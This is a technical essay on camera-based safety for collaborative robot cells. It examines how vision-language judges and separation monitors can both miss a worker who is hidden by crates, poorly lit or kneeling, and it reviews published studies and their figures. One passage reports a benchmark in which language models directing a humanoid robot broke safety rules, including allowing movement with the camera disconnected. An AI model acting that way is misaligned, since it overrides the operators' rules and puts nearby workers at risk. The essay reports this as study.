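Camera-based monitors already depended on neural networks by 2022. Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, mounted a Kinect colour-and-depth camera 3.45 m above a cell with a small robot arm. A neural network found people's heads in the image, a tracker predicted their positions when detection failed, and the depth values placed them in three dimensions. A fixed rule then used these positions to set the robot's speed. The robot stopped for anyone within 0.8 m of its base, ran at half speed out to 1.55 m, and ran at full speed beyond that.

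The team labelled 900 video frames by hand and compared the labels with the system's output. The relevant measure is recall, the share of people actually in a zone whom the system placed there.

| Zone | Robot's response | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.8 m | Stop | 91.5% |
| 0.8 to 1.55 m | Half speed | 81.9% |
| Beyond 1.55 m | Full speed | 57.4% |

Most of the errors were missed detections. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues attribute the low figure in the outer zone to missing depth values at the borders of the image. That is plausible because a circle with a radius of 1.55 m is 3.1 m across, the same as the shorter side of the area the camera covered. Missing a person in the outer zone does no immediate harm, since the robot may run at full speed while someone is there, but it gives the tracker less time to find people before they come closer.

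In the stop zone, the system failed to report the right zone in about one case in twelve. The share of approaches it missed may be lower, because it might have detected the worker in the next frame. But misses in neighbouring frames are not independent, and the paper does not report how long the gaps in detection lasted.

The timing tests missed this problem because they started measuring when the vision system sent its detection. With two people in the scene, the robot took 76.2 ms on average to stop. The team calculated that a worker would need 85.8 ms to get from the edge of the stop zone to the fully extended gripper, and concluded that the robot would always stop in time. But at 30 frames per second, a single missed frame adds a delay of about 33 ms, more than three times the 9.6 ms margin. The actual margin was larger because the robot never extended fully during its task. The zone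 calculation also omitted the allowances for position error, which the team considered negligible.

The York guidance relies even more heavily on a neural network, Mask R-CNN, which finds both the operator and the robot in the overhead image and draws a box around each. The software then classifies the scene by how much the boxes overlap, and no overlap counts as safe. If the network misses the operator, there is no overlap, so the software classifies the scene as safe. The guidance also suggests discarding any detection with a confidence below a threshold such as 80%, so the software would treat a worker recognised with 79% confidence as absent. The guidance notes that later video frames offer further chances to detect the person.

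They also say that the method is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system. A designer could follow that advice by adding a vision-language judge that uses the same camera, but the system would still have only one view of the worker.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes a robot that has a built-in collision stop in addition to the network that sets its speed limits. The stop does not depend on the camera view, so it can limit the harm when the network fails to detect someone, although it does not prevent the robot from touching them.

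### AEGIS, with both layers on one camera

AEGIS, a 2026 research prototype, closely resembles the example cell. It uses a small Niryo arm and one fixed Intel RealSense colour-and-depth camera, which supplies both a geometric safety layer and a vision-language model. The arm's clearance around each obstacle depends on the model's last answer and how old that answer is.

The two layers use the same camera but different detectors, which gives the system some diversity in how it interprets the image. The geometric layer compares each image with a reference taken when the arm starts to carry an object, and treats changed patches as possible obstacles. The vision-language model counts the human hands in the image, and any count above zero makes the arm hold still. But neither layer can detect a person if the arm blocks the camera's view, a limitation the developers acknowledge.

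Their filters create other gaps. The geometric layer ignores any patch that touches the top of the image, because the robot's own arm always enters there. It also ignores patches centred outside the workspace, and it could miss a person who was already in the reference image. The model counts hands, so it may not respond to a forearm whose hand is out of sight. Both layers could therefore miss a person who leans in from the top of the image with their hands hidden behind a box. The developers did not test this case, so the joint miss is plausible but unobserved.

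The most informative failure occurred in a comparison run of a simpler rule, which always used the model's latest answer, however old. The developers had placed a box in the arm's path. The model had classified the box as an object, so the arm needed to keep only a small clearance. Then the geometric layer lost track of the box for four control ticks, the short cycles in which the controller updates its commands. The arm resumed its path because no obstacle was registered. When the software found the box again, the tool was already inside the box's detected footprint.

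The tool was moving outwards at every tick when the log showed an overlap, though calibration error makes the exact depth of the overlap unreliable. An overlap occurred in one of six runs with the simpler rule and in none of three with AEGIS's own rule. Nine runs are too few to show that the AEGIS rule prevents overlaps.

Dropouts occurred in every run of that session, including those with the AEGIS rule, and affected at least 6% of the control ticks during carrying. The camera's depth data was unavailable throughout the session, so the geometric layer used only colour. When depth is available, the system uses it to confirm colour detections, and it also stops if an object appears in the depth data but not in colour for three frames in a row.

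During this detection dropout, a controller on a physical robot treated the lost detection as a clear path. The run is not a recorded joint miss, because the obstacle was a box, the model correctly classified it as not a hand, and neither layer missed a person.

The vision-language layer also had software faults that made the robot more likely to keep moving. If the model's reply contained no readable number, the program counted zero hands and reported the scene as safe. If the monitoring program hit an error, the controller kept using the previous answer. The software measured each answer's age from when the model finished, not from when the camera captured the image, so the evidence seemed more recent than it was. The developers point out that the geometric layer still protects against an obstacle in these cases, but it is then the only working layer, and it depends on the same camera and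 had frequent dropouts in at least one session.

AEGIS cannot provide a joint miss rate. Its model flagged all 10 test images that contained a hand, but the developers had used the same images to choose the model and word the question it was asked. The only person in the trials was one of the developers.

### The Fraunhofer humanoid benchmark

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026), a study from the manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, tested whether language models follow safety rules while directing a humanoid robot. Before each movement, the models are supposed to request the battery level, the camera's status and the distance to the nearest detected person. They do not examine images themselves. The rules limit speed to 30% when someone is within 1 m and require the robot to stop when someone is within 0.5 m.

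In the design for the physical robot, the depth channel of a head-mounted camera supplies the distance to both the language model and a compliance monitor that grades the model's decisions. The camera is not safety-rated, but the team argues that no safety rule depends on its accuracy, because a disconnected camera triggers a protective stop.

That rule covers only faults that show up in the camera's status. If the camera is working but the human detector misses a kneeling worker, the status is still "connected", and no measured distance falls below 0.5 m to trigger the other stop. The language model and the compliance monitor then rely on the same false information about the cell. The two distance rules also depend on accurate measurements, whatever the camera's status.

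The benchmark added errors of up to 0.1 m to its distance readings. The three cloud-based models broke the rules 61 times, and in three of those cases the decision complied with the rules at the measured distance but not at the true distance. The team could identify these cases because the benchmark also contained the true distances. On the physical robot, a monitor that received only the same depth reading would classify these decisions as compliant.

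These results do not measure how often the robot fails to detect a person. The main experiment consisted of 40 sessions of 100 text commands with synthetic sensor readings, and the team repeated it in a preliminary simulation. The only hardware evidence for the camera rule is a single spot check, in which the robot did not move after someone disconnected the camera. In the text sessions, GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, broke even this simple rule, allowing movement with the camera disconnected four times in five sessions that kept the full conversation history.

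### The duplicated channels of an edge safety agent

A safety system with duplicate computers may still have only one view of the scene. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from two matching small computers, each of which detects people and produces its own control signal. The design targets PL d and Category 3 of ISO 13849-1, and Category 3 requires that a single fault not disable the safety function. The language model helps engineers turn the standard into rules at the design stage but does not judge scenes while the robot runs, so the running system has two copies of a classical layer.

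The paper does not establish whether the two computers share a camera. It lists separate memory, storage and power supplies, and describes each computer as processing "raw visual streams" independently, which fits one camera feeding both computers as well as it fits two cameras. A buyer would need to find out which before counting the channels as two views of the worker. The paper describes only one detection model, so even with two cameras, a pose that the model cannot recognise might make both channels fail.

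The fault tests focused mainly on hardware and software health. The system detected a hung processor in about 2 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. It took about 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. A worker can walk 3.2 m in that time. The other channel could protect the worker during the delay only if it had its own working camera rather than sharing the faulty one.

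Huang and colleagues also measured response times over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, one of which contained a partly hidden worker. The longest delay in that scene was 52.6 ms, slightly less than the 57.7 ms in the scene with a clear view. These measurements show that the software responds on time, but not whether its output is correct, since a network can miss a person as quickly as it can find one. The paper gives no miss rate for people.

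### Accident evidence

No public accident report appears to describe a robot that injured someone after both a vision-language judge and a separation monitor had missed that person. The evidence that both could miss the same person comes from how the systems are built and from failures of single components.

The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because few robots yet combine the two layers and the published examples are mostly prototypes. To identify a joint miss, an investigator would need the camera image and both layers' outputs from just before the accident. AEGIS could trace its incident to a four-tick dropout only because every control tick was logged. Without such a log, a joint miss could look the same as a late stop or a lost command. A joint miss also produces no accident report if the robot passes the worker without touching them.

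## Occlusion and poor light, which remove the person from the image

Occlusion and poor light act on the image before either layer receives it, so they link the judge and the monitor more tightly than a fault in either program could. Imagine two identical frames from the overhead camera. In the first, a worker kneels behind a stack of crates, and in the second nobody is there. A program that reads only the current frame has nothing to tell the two cases apart, so

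P(stop | this image, worker hidden) = P(stop | this image, cell empty)

To catch 90% of the workers hidden by occlusion or poor light, a judge would also have to stop the robot in 90% of the empty scenes that look the same. An unusual pose is less of a problem here because the worker is still in the image, and a second model with different training might recognise them.

Occlusion and poor light more often leave a shoulder or a faint outline visible than remove the person completely. The learned and classical layers then differ in how much they can infer from what remains.

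### The floor that an object hides

The overhead camera in the example cell hangs 3.5 m above the floor, directly over the robot. If it hangs at height H, an object of height h hides the floor behind it out to k times the distance of the object's far edge, measured from the point directly below the camera, where

k = H / (H − h)

Suppose the parts bin is 0.6 m wide and stands between 0.4 m and 0.8 m from that point. The table compares the bin alone with the same bin after somebody stacks crates on it.

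| | Bin alone | Bin with crates |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the top | 0.9 m | 1.75 m |
| k | 1.35 | 2 |
| Hidden floor extends to | 1.08 m | 1.6 m |
| Hidden floor area, without the bin's own footprint | 0.29 m² | 1.08 m² |
| Lowest visible point 0.2 m behind the bin | 0.25 m | 1.31 m |

With the bin alone, the camera records most of a worker kneeling behind it. The crates nearly quadruple the hidden area and completely hide someone kneeling just behind them with their head 1.1 m above the floor. If a 1.75 m tall worker stands in the same place, the camera records only the top 44 cm of their body. Both workers are about 1 m from the robot's base, closer than the 1.21 m protective distance calculated earlier.

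The arm is a smaller obstacle, but it moves and is always near the danger. A level section 0.8 m long and 0.15 m wide, at a height of 1.75 m, hides 0.48 m² of floor. One metre above the floor, the hidden strip is about 21 cm wide, enough to cover a hand or forearm but seldom a whole person. The hidden patch moves across the floor at twice the arm's speed. Viewed from directly above, the arm can hide a hand under the gripper, where the robot could crush it.

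According to *CEASE* (2024), which describes a moving-camera system for robot arms, a fixed external camera has to sit higher than the arm to keep a clear view. *Multi-View Active Sensing for Human-Robot Interaction via Hierarchically Connected Tree* (2024) proposes several cameras that turn towards important regions, such as the worker's arms. Laboratory results may understate the problem of occlusion. For example, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports tests of speed and separation monitoring with one depth camera in a layout designed to minimise occlusion.

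### What a second viewpoint recovers

A second camera facing the robot from the far side of the crates, 2.5 m above the floor and 3 m from the robot's base, would have a clear view of the kneeling worker's back. It would also cover all of the 1.08 m² that the overhead camera could not record, except two slivers beside the stack that total about 0.02 m². It would have a long blind area on the robot's side of the crates, but the overhead camera covers most of that floor.

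The benefit of a second camera depends on the angle between the two views. If the cameras are side by side, nearly the same areas of floor will be hidden from both. The benefit also depends on how the software combines the views. The robot should slow or stop if either camera detects a person. Software that requires both cameras to agree would ignore a kneeling worker whom only one camera can see.

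Rozlivek, Svarny and Hoffmann (2023), in *Perirobot space representation for HRI*, describe a way to compare sensor layouts before installation. Their simulation divides the space around the robot into occupied, free and unmonitored parts. They tested one depth camera at 172 positions on the walls and ceiling, facing five directions at each, for a total of 860 poses. In a scene with two people, positions close to the bystander scored much worse because the bystander blocked the view of the operator.

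They also combined a camera with a pressure pad on the floor and a proximity-sensing cover on the robot. For the space around the person, every combination that included the pad scored almost the same on one of their two measures. A pad needs no line of sight, but it senses only the floor it covers. The scores measure how well the sensor data represented the simulated space, so they do not give a miss rate for a real detector.

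A category for unmonitored space is useful even without extra hardware. A monitor that keeps this category can slow the robot near space it cannot check, such as the floor behind crates, instead of treating that space as free, though this reduces output to some extent.

### Trackers that drop a hidden person

A tracker typically predicts a hidden person's position for a limited time and then deletes the track. If the limit is one second and a worker kneels behind crates for 30 seconds, the monitor has no record of them for 29 seconds. Without a limit, a coat that the detector once mistook for a person could keep the robot stopped for hours.

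An unseen worker moving at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of about 8 m² after one second and 32 m² after two. A safer rule is to keep the space behind the crates reserved until a camera has shown it to be empty.

Learned video models do not necessarily supply the missing memory. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), which tests what such models retain about a hidden object, discusses TCOW, an earlier benchmark for tracking objects inside containers and behind obstacles. TCOW's 2023 results showed that video transformers, a common type of neural network for video, were far from having learned that hidden objects continue to exist.

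### How darkness erases a person

Light reaches each pixel as separate photons, and their number varies by chance. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation, called shot noise, is √N. A well-lit pixel with 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%. At 1/512 of that light, the pixel collects about 20 photons and varies by about 4.4, or 23%. The electronics add read noise and faint bands along the rows of the image.

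The camera then rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which can remove the person from the image. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) simulates darkness by dividing each stored pixel value by 2^(ΔEV/2.2), where ΔEV is the drop in exposure. Its harshest level is a drop of 9, which is the same cut to 1/512 of the light. Suppose the worker's jacket has a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the wall behind it 110. After this drop they become 5.87 and 6.46, and both round to 6. Software that later brightens the picture raises both to the same value, so the jacket does not reappear.

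DarkQA contains about 9,400 questions on images of home interiors, which Park and colleagues darkened artificially. Every vision-language model they tested did worse as the images degraded. Brightening the images with software sometimes helped but did not restore performance to its well-lit level. The questions concern rooms and objects, such as whether the image contains a cushion, so we cannot calculate from the decline how often a model would miss a person.

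### Motion blur, glare and exposure lag

A camera can compensate for dim light by exposing each frame for longer, but this blurs anything that moves. A worker who moves 5 cm during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second leaves a 17-pixel smear if the overhead image is 1,280 pixels wide. A shorter exposure reduces the smear but collects fewer photons, which brings back the noise. Adding lamps reduces both the blur and the noise.

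Too much light destroys information as well. A pixel that receives more light than it can measure records the maximum value, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. If a sunlit floor and the worker's pale shirt both reach that value, they look the same in that part of the image. Bright light also scatters inside the lens and lowers the contrast elsewhere in the image.

Automatic exposure lags behind changes in light because the camera sets the exposure of each frame from the brightness of earlier ones. When someone opens a loading door, the image can stay washed out until the exposure adjusts. If that takes half a second, a worker walking in through the door covers 0.8 m before it finishes. Even after the adjustment, a bright patch of floor can make the camera darken the whole image, including a worker in the shade.

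The image checks described earlier could catch many of these faults, but they would work less well when only one corner of the image is dark.

### Depth cameras in darkness and sunlight

Depth cameras respond to light in different ways, depending on how they measure distance.

| Type | Method | In darkness | In strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stereo | Matches details between two images taken side by side | Fails for lack of detail to match | Usually works, unless glare saturates the pixels |
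| Active stereo | Does the same, with a projected infrared pattern to supply detail | Works within the projector's range | The sun drowns out the pattern, leaving only natural detail |
| Time-of-flight | Sends out infrared light and measures how long the reflection takes | Works | Background infrared adds noise, shortens the range and leaves gaps |

Active stereo and time-of-flight cameras emit their own light, so they can still measure depth when it is too dark for the colour image to be useful. But the example cell does not benefit, because its monitor looks up depth only for people it has already found in the colour image. A simple additional check could compare the current depth image with one taken when the cell was empty, and stop the robot if something new stands on the floor.

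Strong sunlight can cause gaps in a time-of-flight camera's output, while the colour image may still show the worker. Clothing that absorbs infrared light can cause similar gaps indoors.

None of the three types helps with full occlusion. A stereo camera's two lenses usually sit only a few centimetres apart, so a stack of crates blocks both.

### How much partial occlusion affects detectors

The most detailed evidence on partly hidden people comes from road traffic. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight human detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Five were designed for pedestrians, and the other three were versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector. The image labels record whether each of 17 points on the body is visible, so the team could compare miss rates when a given point was hidden and when it was visible.

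| Hidden body part | Average rise in the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Ankles, knees or hips | 21.1 percentage points |
| Wrists, elbows or shoulders | 12.2 percentage points |
| Eyes, ears or nose | 4.7 percentage points |

These figures count a detection only if its confidence is at least 0.25. At that threshold, the detectors missed an average of 22.5% of all pedestrians. The gap for hidden legs and hips ranged from about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN, the most reliable detector, to about 30 for the versions of YOLOv12 without extra pedestrian training. Raising the threshold to 0.75, which discards less certain detections, increased the smaller YOLO model's overall miss rate from 19.8% to 62%.

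Hiding any of the 17 body points raised the miss rate. But the figure for each point does not isolate the effect of hiding that point, because a parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well.

The detectors' miss rate was also 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together than for people with open or bent legs. Khoshkdahan and colleagues interpret the first stance as standing still, which in a robot cell would describe a worker waiting beside the bench. The miss rate was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. The gaps barely changed when the team excluded pedestrians who appeared small in the image, so distance does not explain them.

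The street cameras recorded people from roughly eye level. An overhead camera captures a different outline, so the percentages do not transfer directly, but the same kind of occlusion still occurs. Crates hide the legs and hips of a worker standing behind them, which is the condition that hurt these detectors most. All eight performed worse when legs were hidden, which suggests that another detector would also have trouble detecting the same worker. The study does not report how often two detectors missed the same individual.

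### How vision-language models cope with degraded images

Wu, Wu and colleagues (*MonitorVLM*, 2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B to find safety violations in surveillance video from a mine. The model made 243 errors on 2,055 test samples, and the team sorted the errors by the conditions in the scene.

| Condition | Share of errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Too little or too much light | 42.8% | 104 |
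| Camera viewpoint | 25.1% | 61 |
| Heavy occlusion | 23.5% | 57 |
| Several overlapping workers | 8.6% | 21 |

The paper gives bad light and occlusion as shares of the errors but does not report how many samples had bad light, so these figures cannot show that bad light is nearly twice as dangerous as occlusion. The error total also includes 95 false alarms, and in some of the other 148 errors the model reported the wrong rule. A typical failure involved a helmet or safety belt obscured by shadow or glare, and both are smaller targets than a whole person.

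Adding mirrored, darkened and partly masked copies of the training images raised the share of violations found from 65.2% to 79.6%. The masks covered only non-critical parts of the image, so the model did not learn to infer the presence of a hidden worker. The final system found 89.6% of violations, compared with 61.3% for GPT-4o, 59.1% for Gemini 2.5 and 55.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which had the special training. It needed more than 17 seconds per request on eight high-end processors, so it can review recordings but could not stop a robot in time.

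Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2-VL on street images degraded with blur, darkness or black rectangles. They counted an omission whenever a model left out at least one important object, such as a pedestrian or a traffic sign. This measure can hide the effect of degradation, because the omission rates on the clean images were already 94%, 92% and 72% respectively, which left limited room for an increase.

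Omission rates were already high before the images were degraded, so they had little room to rise. Severe blur increased Qwen2-VL's rate to 86%, but covering up to a quarter of the image lowered CLIP's rate to between 80% and 84%. That drop probably reflects a crude measure, since hiding part of a street is unlikely to make pedestrians easier to find. Cheng and Li conclude that degradation causes severe failures, but their omission figures instead support the conclusion that these models often left out important objects even in good conditions.

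They also give examples from an unnamed GPT-family model, which still described pedestrians and cyclists in a very dark image. When a large black rectangle covered the centre of the view, the model answered that it was uncertain whether moving forward was safe. That would be the right response in a robot cell, but a stack of crates there would look like part of an ordinary workplace, unlike the obviously abnormal black rectangle.

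### What adding lidar changed

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, from November 2026, is closer to the judge's task. It tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, all fairly small at 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 34,912 frames from robots moving among people and obstacles. The models classified each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Across 96 combinations of model, input and video length, none recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

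Half of the combinations included the robot's motion and distances from a lidar, a laser range sensor. With 32 frames of video, Qwen recognised 50.4% of potentially unsafe frames when given this extra data, up from 30.9% without it. But when the team compared the 25 recordings one by one, the extra data made no statistically significant difference to Qwen's class-balanced score at any video length. It helped InternVL at some lengths and reduced its accuracy at others.

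The result is also harder to interpret because, for one of the three robots, the team labelled the frames using the lidar distances, so a model that received those distances had part of the answer in its input. The test still supports giving a judge measured distances, which do not depend on room lighting. It does not show that lidar recovers hidden people, because the team did not break down the results by occlusion or darkness. Crates also block laser light, just as they block a camera's view.

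Results were better for recognising danger in advance. Given six camera frames and no lidar, InternVL warned before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. Even under the most generous definition of useful timing, only 18 of those warnings were well timed, while 51 came too early and 15 came too late for the robot to stop. A robot that stopped at every warning would often stop long before it needed to.

### Whether context and memory can reveal a hidden person

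People often infer that someone is out of sight from clues such as a trolley left beside the crates, a shadow on the floor or an open gate. A judge that can make the same inference might slow the robot without detecting the worker's body. This does not contradict the argument about identical images, because a shadow or a trolley makes the two images different.

Models have so far shown only modest ability to infer objects they can't see. *CAPTURe* (2025) asked GPT-4o, InternVL2, Molmo and Qwen2-VL to count objects in a regular, partly covered pattern. People can easily continue the pattern, but the models generally did poorly. *SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to infer the location of an object outside the visible area from a task and the surrounding scene. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 15.2 on the benchmark's CAcc@75 accuracy measure.

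None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may be much better at using faint clues. The studies also used objects, such as cups arranged in a pattern, whose positions are easier to predict than those of workers, who may kneel anywhere.

Memory helps more, because it gives the layers information that the current frame lacks. If the camera recorded a worker walking behind the crates and nobody coming out, the history differs from that of an empty cell even though the current frames match. Wu and colleagues found that using three frames taken one second apart, instead of a single frame, raised the share of violations found by 7.7 percentage points, but they tested actions that take time to recognise, such as jumping from a height. In the early-warning study, longer histories did not help consistently.

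Extra frames can also create false confidence. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, calculate the chance that a detector misses someone on a collision course in all of the m frames available as

P = (1 − P_d)^m

where P_d is the chance of detection in one frame. With a 90% chance per frame and ten frames, the formula gives one failure in ten billion. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume the frames are independent, and a lasting occlusion breaks that assumption. While the crates hide the worker completely, ten frames give the detector no better chance than one.

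Memory does not help with a worker who was already behind the crates when the system started, or who entered through a part of the cell outside the image. No study described here measured how often a model infers that a hidden worker is present in a robot cell. A designer could instead have the judge look for blocked views and slow the robot whenever an object hides floor within the arm's reach. The robot would then run slowly for as long as the crates stayed in place, which gives the operators a good reason to move them or install the second camera.

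## Unusual body poses, which detectors fail to recognise

Suppose the worker kneels in an open, well-lit part of the cell instead of behind the crates. The overhead camera now records the whole body, so the image contains enough information to find the worker. A person detector can still fail if nearly everyone in its training images was standing or walking. Two detectors from different suppliers can miss the same worker because their training datasets can have this same gap, even if the datasets share no images.

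### Why people crouch, bend and lie near robots

In the example cell, the worker bends to refill the bin and crouches to pick up a dropped part. Maintenance brings people even closer, and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that operators, programmers and maintenance workers may be within reach of a robot's arm while they work on it. In one accident OSHA lists as typical, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when somebody tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. The Texas Department of Insurance says many serious robot injuries occur during set-up, testing, repair or cleaning.

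*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. These counts do not show whether the injured people were standing, kneeling or bending, so the concern about posture is based on the kind of work people do near robots. A worker who faints and falls beside a robot is in particular danger because they cannot move out of its way.

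### How low poses drop out of training data

Gritt Robotics operates robots among crews on solar construction sites. Three of its engineers, Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, examined how their own data pipeline treats what they call low poses, meaning kneeling, squatting and deeply bent postures. Pipelines of this kind can lose such people at several points:

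1. Low poses are uncommon in the first place. Ono (2025), in *HitoMi-Cam*, cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in COCO, a public image collection used to train many detectors, are upright.
2. Labelling body joints by hand is expensive, so a detector first searches the footage for people. Anyone it misses gets no label.
3. A second program estimates where each person's joints are. Its estimates tend to be less certain for a folded or partly hidden body.
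4. A quality filter discards the uncertain estimates. Gritt's filter required a detection confidence of at least 0.5 and an average joint uncertainty of at most 150 mm.
5. If engineers train the next detector on what remains, it learns little about low poses and may miss more of them when it searches new footage.

Gritt's library contained 3,762 people after filtering and the removal of near-duplicates, and 84 of them (2.2%) were in low poses. The share was 0.95% in the company's own footage but 10.5% in construction images from elsewhere.

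Agarwal and colleagues then asked how much of this scarcity the filter had caused. They could not use the pipeline's own pose labels to find out, because those labels came from the same joint estimates whose uncertainty had led the filter to reject people. When the team added similar noise to reliable poses, a similar share of them were mislabelled as low. The team therefore identified low poses in four other ways.

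| How the check identifies a low pose | Share passing the filter, relative to other poses |
|---|---|
| Width of the person's box relative to its height | 0.26 |
| Vertical span of the estimated skeleton | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Appearance of the cropped image | 0.50 |
| Pose group, after correcting for camera tilt from the scene | 0.66 |

A value of 0.50 means that a person in a low pose was half as likely to pass the filter as anyone else. None of the checks is fully reliable. For example, a wide box can mean that something hides the person's legs, and nobody has verified the image classifier on the rejected examples. But the checks have different weaknesses and agree on the direction of the effect, so together they are good evidence that the filter removes low poses disproportionately, though they don't show exactly by how much.

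A rough calculation from these ratios suggests that low poses made up 3% to 8% of the detected people before filtering, compared with 2.2% afterwards. The filter therefore worsened an existing shortage, but removing it would still leave low poses a small minority.

The pipeline also makes low poses hard to find afterwards. To correct for camera tilt, it assumes that the direction from a person's ankles to their pelvis is up. This can fail when someone kneels or bends over, and in some images the resulting direction was almost opposite to the one estimated from the surrounding scene. The software may then put a kneeling person in the wrong pose group, so an engineer looking for more kneeling examples would miss them.

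Detectors trained on the same public image collections share this gap. The main detector in Gritt's tests started from COCO, and so did every conventional detector in Ono's. Eckhardt and Lee's t(x), the probability that a randomly chosen detector fails on input x, is then high for a kneeling worker, whoever builds the detectors. Misses also have causes other than rarity. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed pedestrians with straight arms more often than those with a bent elbow, although straight arms were three times as common in the test images.

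### Testing a detector on rendered workers

The filter audit covers only people a detector had already found. To test detection itself, Agarwal and colleagues rendered versions of 200 construction scenes with different human figures in the same positions. One version used the original figures, another used four new figures standing upright, and a third put the new figures in poses from the library. The team tested YOLO11s, a small general-purpose detector they had fine-tuned on 200 public images of construction workers.

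The detector found 54.6% of the new figures when they were upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when they were in the library poses. Part of this drop could be due to size, since a crouching person is shorter in the image. The team therefore selected 130 people who were clear of other people and the image edges, and matched the heights of their bounding boxes in two ways.

| Comparison of posed with upright figures | Change in recall (percentage points) | 95% interval |
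|---|---|---|
| All 968 people, original size | about −17 | −20.3 to −14.4 |
| 130 selected people, original size | −29.2 | −38.1 to −20.8 |
| 130 selected people, upright figures shrunk | −17.7 | −25.6 to −10.2 |
| 130 selected people, posed figures enlarged | −24.6 | −33.3 to −16.4 |

Box height therefore explains roughly 5 to 12 points of the 29-point loss among the selected people. The rest comes from other effects of the pose, such as an unfamiliar outline or limbs that hide parts of the body.

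The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Replacing the original figures with the new ones, both upright, raised recall by about 17 points, as much as the change of pose lowered it. The detector also missed 45% of the upright new figures, compared with 12.5% of people in the real photographs used to set its confidence threshold. Much of its difficulty therefore comes from the rendering, and it was fine-tuned on only 200 images. The team reports one result for all the library poses combined, so the loss for kneeling alone could be larger or smaller.

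From directly overhead, a kneeling worker's head and shoulders look much like a standing worker's, only smaller, so kneeling workers may be easier to detect with the camera in the example cell. A worker who is bent double or lying down would still look very different.

### Whether the judge has the same gap

Agarwal and colleagues also tested OWLv2, a vision-language detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, without fine-tuning it on construction images. The prompts were "person" and "worker". Its recall fell by 14.7 points when the figures changed pose, and by 10 points when their heights matched. In the smaller test of 130 selected people, the interval for its loss includes zero, so that test does not establish a loss.

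Both detectors miss more people in unusual poses despite their different designs, which raises the chance that both will miss the same person. But the team did not count how many people both detectors missed. If both detect the same 100 upright workers, and a change of pose makes one miss 17 of them and the other 15, the number missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 15.

Some vision-language models may not have trouble with unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models pictures of rotated objects and asked them to choose between two names. The best of five conventional vision networks chose correctly 70.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Claude, GPT-4 and SigLIP also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. But Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to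 the 98.9% that people scored with unlimited time.

The test was hard on conventional networks, because another network had already misidentified nearly half of the rotated pictures. It also used objects without backgrounds rather than people. Still, the Gemini result suggests that sufficiently capable models can recognise unfamiliar poses, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger. A judge built on one of them might detect a kneeling worker whom a small, fast detector misses, provided the judge receives the original image and not the detector's output. A designer would have to test this on kneeling workers.

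A judge can also detect a person but misinterpret what they are doing. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026) tested seven models, all small enough to run locally, on video from thermal cameras. Their errors included labelling staggering as "walking" or "turning". One model, Qwen3.6-27B, identified 52.3% of actions correctly. In the example cell, such a judge might mistake a worker who is about to collapse for someone walking past. The monitor could still measure the distance to the worker while they were upright, but it might fail to detect them once they were on the floor.

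### Lidar and thermal cameras with the same gap

Adding a different kind of sensor may not be enough to break the link between the layers. Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) provide the clearest evidence of this in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*. For search-and-rescue robots, they recorded people with a lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. Their dataset, TriSAR-3D, contains about 19,700 annotated frames of people standing, walking, sitting and lying.

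The team trained ten detectors on the full training set, then trained them again after removing everyone who was lying down. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. A detection counts only if its three-dimensional box overlaps the true one by at least 50%. In each pair, the first score is for the full training set and the second is for the reduced one.

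| Detector | Sensors | All poses | Lying people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | 47.1 / 40.6 | 11.0 / 0.1 |
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | 38.6 / 39.7 | 12.0 / 0.3 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 32.6 / 28.3 | 22.1 / 0.0 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 53.4 / 49.4 | 23.8 / 0.1 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, colour | 60.5 / 54.8 | 22.3 / 0.2 |
| PointPainting | Lidar, colour | 43.7 / 41.1 | 1.6 / 0.0 |
| Thermal PointPainting | Lidar, thermal | 52.2 / 39.7 | 2.9 / 0.0 |
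| Tri-BEVFusion | All three | 60.7 / 53.7 | 19.3 / 0.2 |
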